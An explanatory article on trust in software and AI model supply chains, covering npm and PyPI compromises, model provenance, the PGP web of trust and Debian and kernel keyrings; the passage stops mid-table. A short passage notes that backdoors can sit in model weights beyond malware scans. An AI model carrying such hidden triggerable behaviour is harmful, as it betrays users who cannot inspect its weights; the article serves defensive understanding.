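# Trust networks for open-source software and AI models

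## What do people trust when they install a package or download a model?

A trust network is a record of who vouches for whom, or for what, that people can use to judge strangers. Developers of open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, copy and change, have built such networks since the 1990s because they constantly run code that strangers wrote. Companies run such code too. Albrecht and Reitmann (2026), in *DCI*, cite audits of 1,000 commercial projects in which 96% contained open-source components, and those components made up 74% of the code. Artificial intelligence (AI) models now reach users in much the same way, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes their supply chain as increasingly similar to the one for software.

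### Installing a package

A package is a bundle of code with a name and a version number. Developers publish it on a registry, a public service from which anyone can install it. The main registry for JavaScript is npm, and the one for Python is PyPI. Programs use the npm package axios to send requests over the web. Cisco Talos' *Axios npm supply chain incident* puts its downloads at up to 100 million a week. Suppose a volunteer finds a bug in axios. The volunteer copies the source code from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, fixes the bug, and sends the project a pull request, which is a request to include the fix. That makes the volunteer a contributor. A maintainer, someone with authority to accept changes or publish releases, reads the pull request, perhaps asks for tests, and merges it into the project's code.

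Users see no change to a package until someone publishes a new version. A maintainer may upload the release by hand, or an automated workflow may build and publish it, and the registry accepts either if the upload comes with valid credentials. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compared five registries and found that they differ considerably in how much a user can learn about the publisher. npm names the account behind every release. PyPI names a publisher only if the upload carries an attestation (here, a signed statement of which workflow produced a specific file), and only 40% of the sampled PyPI packages had one on any release. RubyGems, the registry for Ruby, names nobody in its version records.

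The command `npm install axios` fetches the axios package and its dependencies, the other packages its code needs to run. It also fetches the packages that those dependencies need. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) cites a 2019 count that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. On PyPI, the longest dependency chain that *PyPitfall* (2025) found has 23 levels and includes 117 dependencies. The user chose only the package at the top. *Software Supply Chain Security of Web3* (2025) observes that developers often run the rest without ever reviewing the code or vetting its maintainers.

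Until July 2026, npm also automatically ran any install scripts that came with the dependencies. These are small programs that run during installation. Version 12 of npm, released that month, runs such a script only if the user has approved it, as described in GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). This prevents malware from running automatically through install scripts, but users must now also decide whether to trust a stranger's script.

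An attacker had used that route on 31 March 2026 to publish two new versions of axios with its lead maintainer's stolen npm credentials. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* (2026) reports that both versions added a dependency that ran malicious code after installation. Both stayed available for about three hours. No contributor had proposed the change and no maintainer had reviewed it, because the attacker came in at the publishing step, after code review. npm's record for one of the two versions listed the same account as the genuine release before it.

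### Downloading a model

The main part of a downloadable AI model is its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Olmo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers document their work unusually fully. Developers of such a model collect and clean a large body of text, then pretrain the model on it, which is the long and expensive stage. Next they fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to give it particular skills. Finally they upload the weights to a model hub, the equivalent of a package registry. The best-known hub, Hugging Face, hosts over 2 million models in version-controlled folders, with model cards that describe a model's uses and limits.

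Developers use other models at nearly every stage of building a new one. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents an AI system that traces a model's ancestry through public documents. For Olmo 3, it found hundreds of upstream models and datasets. Some of these models had converted scanned pages into text, and others had rewritten training material. Qwen3 32B supplied answers from which Olmo 3 learned which responses to prefer, and also judged Olmo 3's own answers during another stage of training. Across four releases, the researchers verified 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps, including several that the developers had not known about. The true number is probably higher, since the system can find only documented dependencies.

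Once a model is on the hub, other people build on it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) defines a derived model as one that inherits an earlier model's weights and then goes through more training, merging with other models, or quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 98,436 models, about 90% of those it collected, back to 161 base models. Most had been fine-tuned no more than twice, though the longest chain had 40 rounds. Someone who downloads a hobbyist's fine-tuned model therefore relies on the hobbyist, the makers of the base model, and anyone who modified it in between.

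People who download a model also rely on packages, because weights need software to run. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, put together a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and found that it depended on 11,508 packages.

A programmer can, at least in principle, read a package's source code, but nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading its weights. With some software, an independent party can also rebuild the package from source and compare hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any part of the file changes. An outsider can't check a model this way by repeating its training, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore conclude that a model's hash authenticates the file but reveals nothing about the process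 that produced it.

A model file can carry ordinary malicious code too. In February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them. Hugging Face's malware scans can catch such code, but a backdoor, hidden behaviour that an attacker can later trigger, may be in the weights themselves, which contain no code for a scan to detect.

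### Keys and signatures

The usual way to show where a file came from is a digital signature. The signer's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a file, the software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the file. The check fails if even one character of the file has changed, and without the private key nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, sign their releases so that users can confirm that a download is identical to what the developers had on their own workstations, even if the download server has been compromised.

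All of this depends on the private key staying secret. Anyone who copies it can sign as its owner, so Ryabitsev's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* advises kernel developers to move their keys to a small hardware device that never releases them. The name on a public key doesn't prove who owns it, because anyone can generate a key and label it with any name. Somebody has to vouch that the key belongs to the person it names, and one way to do that is to sign it with their own key.

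### Four claims about a file

A person about to run a stranger's file may want to know who made it, whether anyone has altered it since, whether the maker is competent, and whether the maker means well. Signatures provide evidence about the first two. The last two are judgements about a person, and trusting someone with one task doesn't necessarily mean trusting them with another. Albrecht and Reitmann use an example from social psychology, in which an owner trusts a pet sitter with the cat but not with the car.

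People can easily mistake a good answer to one question about trust for an answer to the others. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns against this with the example of a file called sampleproject-4.0.0.tar.gz, whose attestation names the GitHub project pypa/sampleproject. The attestation proves that the file came from that project unmodified, but the user still has to decide whether to trust the project.

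On 11 May 2026, attackers got their own code to run inside the automated release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and published 84 malicious package files. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), a review from the project behind a widely used standard for build records, the files carried valid attestations that named the right repository and workflow. A user who checked them would have learned, correctly, that the files came from TanStack's own process and had not been altered since, but not that they were malware. TanStack's developers were honest, but they had misconfigured a workflow. Securing a release process takes different skills from writing libraries.

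Weak proof of origin does not make a file bad. The maintainers of semver, another npm package, published version 6.3.1 by hand to give users of an older version a security fix, so it lacked the build evidence that earlier releases had. An optional setting in pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, blocks any release with weaker evidence than earlier ones. When Santos-Grueiro tried to install 1,000 popular packages with the setting on, 16 failed, 14 of them because of this semver release.

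### Three kinds of failure

*ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025) proposes rating contributors' security records and distinguishes three ways the person behind a change can let a project down.

The most ordinary risk is an honest mistake. The contributor is who they appear to be and means no harm, but lacks the experience to avoid introducing a weakness. *ARMS* illustrates this with a 2019 outage at Dexcom, whose glucose monitors stopped sending alerts to people with diabetes, though that case concerns a company's own engineers rather than an outsider contributing to an open project. In a case closer to package installation, AI systems that write code sometimes recommend a package that does not exist. An attacker can then register the invented name and wait for a person or an automated agent to install it.

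A patient attacker can also build a reputation in order to deceive. Identity and file checks may all pass, and the contributor may be highly competent, but the attacker uses helpful work to hide a bad intention. This happened with XZ Utils, a compression tool whose helpful new co-maintainer turned out in 2024 to have planted a backdoor.

Impersonation is different because the trusted person has done nothing wrong. In July 2018, attackers obtained the npm credentials of a maintainer of ESLint, a tool for checking JavaScript code, and published malicious updates under that maintainer's name. The axios attack also used a maintainer's npm account, but it began with another impersonation. In an account that Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list, the axios maintainer described being approached by someone posing as a company's founder, who supplied a convincing Slack workspace,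 apparent colleagues and a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date and installed the missing item, which gave the attacker control of the computer and, through it, the npm account. When users began to report the malicious releases on the project's GitHub page, the attacker used the maintainer's GitHub account to delete their reports.

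Kalu and colleagues exclude impersonation from their proposal because a record of someone's past conduct doesn't help once another person is using the account. They intend to cover reputations built to deceive, but concede that their measures capture expertise and behaviour, not intent, and that no reputation system works against an insider who deliberately earns trust over time. They add that such an attack requires a great deal from the attacker. Their approach is therefore best suited to honest mistakes.

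### Three ways to vouch

Assurance may come from a central authority, a single body that everyone trusts. Registries act as central authorities when they confirm a maintainer's identity by email or through a login with another service. Certificate authorities do so when they confirm to a web browser that a site owns its address. Users have little to do, but they all depend on the honesty and security of one operator.

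In a web of trust, participants certify one another, and each user decides whose certifications to rely on. Linux kernel developers sign each other's keys after conferences. Since intruders broke into the kernel.org servers in 2011, the site's administrators have insisted that trust belongs with the developers and never with the servers. A web of trust has no single operator to corrupt, but it requires far more work from everyone involved.

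Record-based reputation comes from what a party has done. For example, users of the programming forum Stack Overflow earn points for their answers. This kind of reputation can offer some evidence of competence, which a certified name cannot. But newcomers have no record, and a record is only useful if it belongs to the person now using the name.

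## How did the PGP web of trust work, and why did it decline?

Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which Philip Zimmermann wrote in the early 1990s, is a program for encrypting and signing emails and files. Its users built the best-known web of trust. Other programs now follow the same standard, OpenPGP, and the most widely used is the free GNU Privacy Guard (GnuPG). Zimmermann intended PGP for email, but developers soon used it to sign software too. In 2019, Hansen wrote in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack* that people used OpenPGP more for checking downloaded Linux packages than for anything else.

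### Signing a key

Suppose Ana downloads a key labeled with Ben's name from a public server. If an attacker made that key, the attacker can read whatever Ana encrypts with it and can sign malware that appears to come from Ben. In *PGP User's Guide, Volume I*, Zimmermann (1994) called protecting public keys from such tampering the hardest problem in using public-key cryptography in practice.

Ana can check with Ben that the key is his. Her software computes the key's fingerprint, a short hash of the key, and Ben reads out the fingerprint of his own copy, in person or over the phone. If the two match, Ana vouches for Ben's key by signing it with her own private key. She sends the signed copy back to Ben, who collects signatures from other people as well. Someone who has never met Ben but trusts Ana's judgement can then accept his key without repeating the check. Zimmermann called a person in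 Ana's position an introducer.

Zimmermann told users to sign a key only if they knew firsthand who owned it. They could use a key on an introducer's word but were not to sign it on that basis, since hearsay could then spread from signer to signer. Many developers checked keys at key-signing parties, conference gatherings where people compare fingerprints and identity documents. GnuPG lets signers record how carefully they verified the owner's identity, and the highest level involves inspecting a passport and exchanging emails with the owner. But according to GnuPG's *How to change the configuration*, signatures make no claim about the level of checking by default, and the program accepts such signatures. Other users may therefore be unable to tell how thorough a check was.

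Signing a key certifies only who owns it. Zimmermann wrote that users could sign a sociopath's key without risking their credibility, as long as the key really belonged to the sociopath. Ana's signature on Ben's key is therefore not evidence that he writes good code or means well.

### Valid keys and trusted owners

PGP distinguishes between whether a key is valid and whether its owner is trusted to sign other keys. A key is valid if it belongs to the person it names. Owner trust, as GnuPG's documentation calls it, is the user's judgment of whether that person takes enough care when signing other people's keys. The user has to supply this judgment, but the software can work out validity.

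GnuPG has four levels of owner trust: unknown, none, marginal and full. Every new key starts at unknown, and full trust means that the owner's signature is as good as the user's own. These ratings stay private on the user's computer. They are meant to reflect the owner's competence as well as honesty. Zimmermann illustrated why with a friend whom he trusted not to lie. The friend was gullible and trusted the President not to lie, but that did not mean Zimmermann trusted the President.

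GnuPG's *Validating other keys on your public keyring* gives the rule that combines the ratings with the signatures. By default, a key is valid if it meets two conditions:

- it carries a signature from the user, from one fully trusted owner, or from three marginally trusted owners; and
- the chain of signatures from the user's own key to this one is no more than five steps long.

A signature counts only if the signer's own key is valid. PGP's early defaults were different. In version 2.6.2, two marginally trusted introducers were enough to validate a key, and introducers could certify other introducers to a depth of four levels (Zimmermann, 1994, *PGP User's Guide, Volume II*). Users of either program can change these numbers.

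Suppose Ana has checked and signed the keys of Ben, Carla and Dev, so all three keys are valid for her. She thinks each of them is fairly careful about signing keys, so she gives each marginal trust. She then downloads a program signed by Erik, a developer she has never met. Ben and Carla have signed Erik's key. Two such signatures were enough under the 1994 defaults, but GnuPG requires three, so Erik's key is not yet valid for Ana. Later, Dev meets Erik and signs his key too. Once Ana's copy of the key includes Dev's signature, GnuPG treats the key as valid, and she can conclude that the program came from Erik.

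Erik has also signed Farah's key. Erik's key is valid for Ana, but his signature does not make Farah's key valid for her, because she has not given him any owner trust. If she got to know Erik and gave him full trust, Farah's key would become valid immediately.

This arrangement offers considerable protection against a Sybil attack, in which one person creates many fake identities that vouch for one another. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) points out that the fake signers count only if Ana has given them owner trust by hand, which she is unlikely to do for strangers. The protection disappears if users assign trust automatically. In *How to find and verify a trust path?*, Jägenstedt (2013) suggested giving marginal trust to every key in the world and requiring some number of signatures, so that an attacker would have to deceive that many people.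 Daniel Kahn Gillmor, an OpenPGP developer, replied that one person can hold many keys and certify with all of them.

However, the web doesn't reach very far. In *PGP Web of Trust Misconceptions*, Finney objected to the popular idea that any chain of signatures between two people lets them communicate securely. If Ana's chain to a stranger runs through four other people, it is useless to her unless she knows and trusts all four as introducers. In practice, she can check the keys only of people she knows and of people they know. Finney proposed a stronger kind of signature that would vouch for someone's care in signing keys as well as their identity. PGP 5 and later support trust signatures, which let a user delegate some of this judgement, and GnuPG takes them into account by default.

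### Measuring the public web

Users shared their keys through keyservers, public directories that accepted keys and signatures from anyone. Researchers could download the whole collection and draw a trust graph, with each key as a point and each signature as an arrow from the signer's key to the key it certified.

In January 1996, Neal McBurnett wrote a program to find the largest strongly connected set in the PGP web of trust, meaning the largest group of keys in which a chain of signatures leads from every key to every other. The size of this set roughly indicates how many people the web could serve, since its members can at least find a path to one another. *Analysis of PGP keyserver web of trust* (McBurnett, 1996) reported a set of 1,291 keys. The average shortest chain was 6.4 signatures long, and the longest was 21.

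By December 1996 the set had grown to 2,047 keys, while the next-largest had only 16, according to McBurnett's *PGP Web of Trust Statistics* (1996). McBurnett counted 3,100 in a 1997 update, but attributed part of the growth to a more complete source of keys. Ulrich and colleagues repeated the analysis on a much larger snapshot from December 2009.

| Snapshot | Source | Keys on the server | Largest strongly connected set | Share of all keys |
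|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | McBurnett | 34,671 | 2,047 | 5.9% |
| December 1997 | McBurnett | 57,582 | 3,100 | 5.4% |
| December 2009 | Ulrich and colleagues | 2,725,504 | 44,952 | 1.6% |

The set kept growing, but the number of keys outside it grew much faster. In the 2009 snapshot, only about 12% of keys were both still usable and linked to another key by a valid signature.

The web was fairly sturdy for the minority inside the set. Ulrich and colleagues had to remove 14,000 keys at random before the set shrank by half. Removing the keys of three organisations that certified large numbers of users left 42,455 keys still connected. But the average shortest chain was about six signatures long, just over GnuPG's limit of five. Within that limit, the best-connected key could reach about 40,100 others, but three-quarters of the keys could reach no more than about 30,500.

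Most keys in the set also carried only one or two signatures from other members, so three marginally trusted members could not have vouched for them. Anyone who wanted to rely on such a key had to fully trust one of its signers as an introducer.

All of these figures are upper limits, because the public graph showed who had signed whose key but not owner trust, which the validity rule also requires and which was stored on users' own computers. McBurnett also cautioned against reading too much into the word "trust", since a signature usually indicated only some confidence that a key matched an email address.

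### Effort, stale keys and privacy

Using the web of trust properly takes a lot of work. People have to meet, compare fingerprints, sign keys, and then decide how far they trust each signer. GnuPG's manual says that even security-conscious users rarely do this thoroughly. Its evidence is only anecdotal, but Ulrich and colleagues similarly found in their data that most people who had uploaded a key took little part in signing.

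According to the manual, people instead tend to use an informal version of trust on first use. They accept the first key they see for someone and become suspicious only if a different one appears later. This takes almost no effort but gives much weaker protection, since it shows only that a key has stayed the same, not that it was genuine to begin with.

Revoking keys was also difficult. A user whose private key was stolen could publish a revocation, a signed notice that others should stop using the key. PGP had no central list of revoked keys, so in 1994 Zimmermann advised users to send the notice to as many people as possible and hope it reached everyone. A user who no longer had the private key could not sign a revocation with it, and had to ask people informally to disable the old key on their own computers.

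Leiding and Dähn (2016), in *Dead Letters to Alice*, tried to measure how much of the collection was out of date. They took 3.18 million distinct email addresses from an October 2014 keyserver snapshot. During 2015, they checked whether each address existed by starting to deliver a message to its mail server and stopping before sending any content. About 41% of the addresses were dead, because the mailbox did not exist or the domain could not receive mail. Leiding and Dähn confirmed that 35% worked and could not determine the status of the rest.

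Users had no easy way to contact the owners of a large share of the keys, because the email addresses on them no longer worked, yet the usual measurements of the web counted these keys like any others. An address is only a rough guide to whether a key is still in use, since an owner may keep signing software with a key after its address stops working, or lose the private key while the address still works.

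Taking part also meant giving up some privacy. A key signature often records that two people met, and roughly when, and keyservers published these records permanently. Ulrich and colleagues used software to find tightly connected communities in the graph. In about half of them, at least 80% of the keys had email addresses under the same top-level domain, such as a country's. In about 40% of the communities found by one method, people had made their signatures within 30 days of each other, as one would expect after a key-signing party. Ulrich and colleagues saw this as good news, because people who know each other can better judge each other's signatures. But the same analysis could help someone map a group of activists or find out which developers to impersonate.

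Effort was probably the most important of these problems, because it affected everyone who might have joined. It also explains why so few keys had signatures from other people. Stale keys mainly made the web less useful to people already in it. It is hard to know how many people stayed away to protect their privacy, since they would have left no trace on the keyservers.

### The 2019 flooding

A more basic weakness of keyservers was that anyone could attach a signature to anyone else's key, and nobody could remove it. Hansen, who took part in the original discussions in the early 1990s, explains that this was deliberate, because PGP's supporters feared that governments would force keyserver operators to replace or delete keys. They therefore designed the servers only to add information, and to compare their collections regularly so that each could restore anything missing from another. Revoking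 a signature only added a second one cancelling it.

OpenPGP set no limit on the number of signatures on a key, and the keyservers could handle up to about 150,000 per key. Developers had known for years that an attacker could exploit this. Someone had already attached about 5,000 junk signatures to the key of Werner Koch, GnuPG's lead developer. In June 2019, unknown attackers flooded the keys of Hansen and Gillmor. In *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, Gillmor counted about 55,000 bogus certifications on his key, which took up 17 megabytes. Hansen's key had just short of 150,000.

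These signatures could not make a false key valid, because users had given no owner trust to the people who supposedly made them. But there were so many that GnuPG could no longer import Gillmor's key from the keyservers in the usual way, and it slowed down badly for users who already had the key. Checking one of his signatures on a software project's source code took 145 seconds of processor time instead of less than one. Hansen worried that if someone flooded a Linux distributor's key, computers that fetched it might be unable to verify security updates.

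The keyserver network was also hard to repair. Yaron Minsky had written its main software, SKS, to demonstrate an idea from his doctoral thesis. By 2019, Hansen wrote, nobody in the keyserver community felt qualified to overhaul it. The network had no central authority, so each server's operator would have had to agree to install any new software. Hansen thought the network was beyond saving and advised high-risk users to leave it at once. In PortSwigger's *Long-feared attack blows apart fragile system of trust*, the cryptographer Matthew Green called the attack a powerful argument for replacing the OpenPGP infrastructure altogether.

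Others put more of the blame on GnuPG. Neal (2019), a developer of the rival OpenPGP program Sequoia, called the attack irresponsible but argued that tools meant to protect people from hostile governments should withstand it. Sequoia took about five seconds to import Hansen's flooded key, compared with a tenth of a second for a normal key, and the flooded key did not noticeably slow down work with other keys.

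### What changed afterwards

A new keyserver, launched shortly before the attack, avoided the problem by not distributing signatures from third parties. It ran Hagrid, a program Neal had helped develop. Hagrid also withheld the name and email address on a key until the owner of the address agreed to publish them. Users could still fetch revocations and other updates, but they could no longer see who had vouched for a key.

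GnuPG soon made a similar change. Koch (2019), in *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers*, announced on 9 July that the program would by default ignore all signatures other people had made on a key downloaded from a keyserver. Koch acknowledged in a note, reproduced in Arch Linux's *Commit in gnupg/trunk (PKGBUILD self-sigs-only.patch)*, that the change made keyservers unusable for the web of trust. In the earlier example, Ana could still download Erik's key, but GnuPG would by default ignore Dev's signature on it.

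This caused trouble for Arch Linux, whose package manager, pacman, relied on such signatures to recognise new members of the packaging team. In a bug report titled *2.2.17 release is broken by design and breaks pacman*, Schwartz (2019) objected that GnuPG's developers had known about the weakness for years, and that the remedy had removed everyone's web of trust when only two keys seemed to have been flooded. Arch's GnuPG maintainer agreed that the change was more serious than he had thought, and restored the old behaviour the next day.

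Four years later, in May 2023, the Python registry PyPI began ignoring the PGP signatures that developers uploaded with their packages. Donald Stufft's announcement on the PyPI blog cited an audit by William Woodruff, a security engineer, of about 50,000 signatures from the previous three years. Developers had made them with 1,069 different keys. About 30% of the keys were missing from the major public keyservers, and only 36% of all the keys could be meaningfully verified. Even if those verifiable keys had made every signature, the signatures would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that time. Stufft concluded that these results did not justify even the modest effort of supporting the feature.

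Most of PyPI's users would therefore not have benefited from checking PGP signatures, however good the web of trust behind them. When a signature did exist, they often could not obtain a usable key, let alone find an introducer to vouch for it. Newer systems such as Sigstore avoid this problem by issuing short-lived certificates tied to an existing login, so developers don't have to maintain a key for years.

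### The defenders' reply

Supporters of OpenPGP argue that these failures came from bad tools and a badly designed directory, and that people can still usefully certify each other's keys. Neal described two ways for keyservers to distribute third-party signatures again. They could publish a signature only after the owner of the signed key approved it, which would keep out junk. Or they could list signatures under the signer's key instead of the recipient's. An attacker could still produce any number of signatures, but they would appear under the attacker's key, which nobody would look up. With this second method, however, users would reveal to the server which introducers they trusted when they requested those introducers' signatures.

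Webs of trust also remain in use. GnuPG's manual still gives the web of trust as the default model for new users, and Sequoia has a separate tool, sq-wot, for computing one. *Pretty graphics for the Web of Trust* (Runge, 2023) demonstrates sq-wot on Arch Linux. A small group of people hold Arch's main signing keys and use them to certify the keys of the developers who build its packages. Arch accepts a packager's key only if it has at least three of these signatures. In sq-wot, a full certification is worth 120 points, so Runge required 360 and set the tool to trust five main keys from the start. It found three separate paths to each of Runge's two keys, one of which was being retired. When Runge raised the requirement to 600 points, or five signatures, only one of the keys passed.

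Arch's web avoids most of the difficulties that weakened the public one. Its members belong to one project, every path is one step long, and users get the keys and signatures in a package instead of having to collect them from strangers. This fits Ulrich and colleagues' conclusion that the web of trust worked best in small neighbourhoods and among people who signed keys often. Debian and the Linux kernel also maintain collections of their own developers' keys.

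Zimmermann wanted users to choose their own introducers, and described PGP as being for people who "prefer to pack their own parachutes". Arch's users normally accept the introducers the project has chosen, which saves them work but makes them depend on the holders of a few main keys.

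## How do Debian and the Linux kernel vouch for their developers?

Debian and the Linux kernel kept their webs of trust after the public one had largely stopped working. Debian is an operating system, usually built on the Linux kernel, that volunteers have maintained since 1993. In both projects, as in Arch Linux, administrators decide which keys to accept and distribute a maintained collection of them. Developers also have a reason to take part, because without an accepted key, a Debian developer cannot upload packages or vote, and a kernel developer will rarely get an account on kernel.org, the site that hosts the kernel's code.

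### Debian's curated keyring

Any Debian developer can upload packages without supervision, and millions of computers may then run them. Debian considers passwords too weak for this and identifies its developers by their PGP keys. A small team maintains the keyring, the collection of keys that Debian accepts, and tries to release a new version about once a month. Wolf and Quiroga (2018), in *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust*, call this a curated web of trust. Developers sign each other's keys as in any web of trust, but a key gives access only once it is in the keyring. In December 2016 Debian's active keyrings held about 1,500 keys, while the public keyservers held over 4 million.

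A newcomer needs signatures from existing developers, which usually means meeting some of them. Developers announce their travel plans on a private mailing list to arrange signature exchanges along the way, and many sign keys at DebConf, the project's yearly conference. Debian also expects an existing developer to recommend the applicant, and tests applicants on their technical skills and the project's principles. Unlike a key signature alone, a place in the keyring is therefore some evidence of competence.

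Debian has had trouble getting people to check identities carefully. At DebConf's key-signing parties, participants used to stand in two lines and check everyone else's identity documents. In 2006 a well-known developer took part with an official-looking document from the Transnational Republic, which is not a real state. Wolf and Quiroga argue that nobody could be thorough with more than 150 people to check, and that each person gave the documents only a quick look because everyone else was checking them too.

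Since 2007, participants have first confirmed that they all hold the same list of keys, then met for relaxed conversations during the conference. They collect fewer signatures this way, but Wolf and Quiroga consider each one more meaningful. Across eleven of these parties, Wolf and Quiroga found that the average key was directly connected to between 3% and 15% of the participants' keys at the time of the party, and to between 6% and 27% fifteen weeks later. The parties helped, but most pairs of participants still had no direct connection.

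### Replacing old keys

By 2009, nearly 90% of the keys in Debian's keyring were 1,024 bits long. That length had seemed safe in the 1990s, but Debian's developers feared that a medium-sized organisation could break such keys. A replacement key starts with no signatures, so its owner has to collect them all again. After years of reminders, Debian announced in July 2014 that it would stop accepting the short keys in January 2015.

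The deadline cut off 252 developers, about a quarter of the project. Two and a half years later, 167 of the removed keys still had no replacement. Wolf and Quiroga suspect that most of their owners had stopped participating long before. Debian later began automatically asking developers who seemed inactive whether they were still involved. In the first month, 20 said they were not, and 16 of those had 1,024-bit keys. This supports the suspicion, although 16 people are a small part of the group.

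Debian's signatures normally never expire, so the keyring had not shown that these developers were gone. Two people who have signed each other's keys have no reason to sign them again, and their signatures stay valid even if they lose touch.

Wolf and Quiroga found traces of this in maps of the keyring. In January 2009 the keys formed one dense cluster. The best-connected developers were among the first to replace their keys, and they exchanged new signatures with the people they still met. By 2014 the keys formed two clusters of similar size with fairly weak links between them. Wolf and Quiroga coloured the signatures by age and saw that the recent ones were grouped together. They judged this pattern by eye and did not test it numerically. Some Debian developers have since discussed using signatures that expire, which would better reflect whether people still know each other.

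The study also followed keys from July 2008 to July 2016 to see how long their owners stayed. Each additional signature on a developer's key was associated with a 0.83% lower risk of leaving at any given time, so a developer with the average of about 12 signatures had roughly a 10% lower risk than one with none. The signatures may not have caused the lower risk, since active developers go to more conferences and collect more signatures there. Wolf and Quiroga suggest that such an analysis could measure trust objectively, but it measures how long developers stay, and a patient attacker may stay for years.

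### The kernel's dispute over passports

After the 2011 break-in at kernel.org, its administrators turned to the PGP web of trust to recognise developers without relying on the servers. An older kernel.org page, *The following keys are listed for torvalds*, names six senior developers as trust anchors, including Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator. A direct signature from any of them was enough to vouch for a developer.

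In October 2011, kernel developers argued in the mailing-list thread *kernel.org status* about what a signer should check before signing another developer's key. Adrian Bunk, a developer returning after an absence, wanted kernel.org to publish clear requirements, as Debian had. Frank Eigler asked what threat a passport check would prevent, and whether anyone believed that an impostor had spent years sending a colleague's patches, talking on the phone as that colleague and attending conferences in their place. Bunk answered that key signing is an identity check, and Valdis Kletnieks accused him of dodging the issue.

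Ted Ts'o certified Torvalds's key after a phone call, without ever having seen his government ID. He recognised Torvalds's way of speaking, and they had years of shared history. This made him far more certain of Torvalds's identity than he would be of a Debian developer's after a hurried look at an ID card at a conference, especially since fake cards are easy to get. However, he also relied on Torvalds's employer, the Linux Foundation, to have checked his official documents, as US employment law requires.

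Thomas Gleixner went further, arguing that a web of trust grows out of personal relationships and that signing a key merely expresses them. When Bunk asked whose signatures he needed, Gleixner replied that no number of signatures would make the community trust him again. In another message, Gleixner wrote that a signature from Torvalds on Bunk's key would show with some certainty that the key was Bunk's, but would not entitle Bunk to an account. The two messages are consistent if a signature is evidence of identity and admission is a separate decision.

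A participant named Jon proposed that developers with well-established keys sign a random message on the spot to prove they control those keys. He saw no need to know anything more about who they really were.

A passport connects a key to a legal name, which matters if someone may later want to sue or prosecute the key's owner. Maintainers usually want to know whether the key belongs to the person who wrote the earlier patches, and a working relationship is evidence of that. Consistent signatures can also show this without anyone signing the key, since a hundredth patch signed with the same key as the first 99 very probably came from the same person.

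### Joining the kernel's web today

Kernel.org now favours vouching by people who have worked with the developer. Accounts are for maintainers and other prominent kernel developers, and applicants normally need signatures from at least two existing account holders. *Getting a kernel.org account* explains that a signer is in effect stating, "I have worked with this person and I vouch for their identity", and that the aim is not to verify government documents.

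Developers can do this by video if they have met the applicant before or worked with them for some time. The applicant sends the signers a public key before the call. During the call, the signers identify the applicant by appearance or by discussing patches and conversations they have shared. The applicant then reads the key's fingerprint aloud, and the signers check it against the key they received. The administrators tell signers to insist on a webcam and to watch for deepfakes. Shared memories are a useful extra check, but an impostor could study much of the kernel's work on its public mailing lists.

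The requirement for the keyring is lower. According to *Kernel developer PGP keyring*, regular contributors can have their keys included with one signature from someone whose key is already in it. This lets the administrators trace every key back to Torvalds's.

Kernel.org advises users to give full trust to Torvalds's key, which makes the keys he has signed valid. For keys further along a path, users must still rate their trust in the people in between. GnuPG limits these paths to five steps by default.

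### Distributing the kernel's keys

The 2019 flooding attack on the keyservers made it harder for kernel developers to get each other's keys. In *Distributing kernel developer PGP keys via pgpkeys.git*, Ryabitsev (2019) explained that people had stopped sending updates to the keyservers, and that many servers had already shut down because of European privacy law. The newer keyservers removed the signatures that the web of trust needed. Many developers instead relied on a directory run by kernel.org, which meant trusting the servers again.

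Ryabitsev, who manages IT for the Linux Foundation's projects, therefore set up a Git repository of developers' keys, similar to Debian's keyring. It includes diagrams of each key's paths to Torvalds. It leaves out signatures from keys outside the collection, so outsiders can't flood it with signatures.

A reader of the Linux news site LWN objected that the repository was on kernel.org, so an attacker who took over the site could replace every key and forge all the signatures between them. Jonathan Corbet (2019), in *Maintaining the kernel's web of trust*, replied that users need only trust Torvalds's key, which is widely known and available elsewhere. The forged signatures would not lead back to the real key. This works for anyone who already has the right key, but a newcomer who gets everything from kernel.org has no protection.

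In the 2025 post *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1*, Uwe Kleine-König warned that many long-standing kernel developers had certified each other's keys with SHA-1, a hash function that GnuPG and other programs no longer consider secure. A program that rejects those signatures may no longer find a chain of signatures leading to a developer's key, even though the developer has done nothing wrong. Keys also expire, and kernel.org emails account holders 30, 10 and 3 days beforehand. Owners can extend a key's expiry date without collecting new signatures, but the administrators still add each updated key to the keyring by hand.

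### Linux ID and First Person credentials

Linux ID, the proposed replacement for the kernel's PGP web of trust, uses First Person credentials. It began in October 2024, when Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, responded to the XZ backdoor by asking for a way for developers to prove that they were real people with real relationships, without a central identity database. *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, a progress report from LF Decentralized Trust, the Linux Foundation group responsible, argues for replacing PGP because the current web exposes developers' relationships and takes too much manual work to extend to thousands of other projects.

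The scheme has four main parts.

| Part | Who creates or issues it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized identifier | The holder | The holder controls the keys currently attached to the identifier |
| Relationship credential | Another person | That person has confirmed a direct relationship with the holder |
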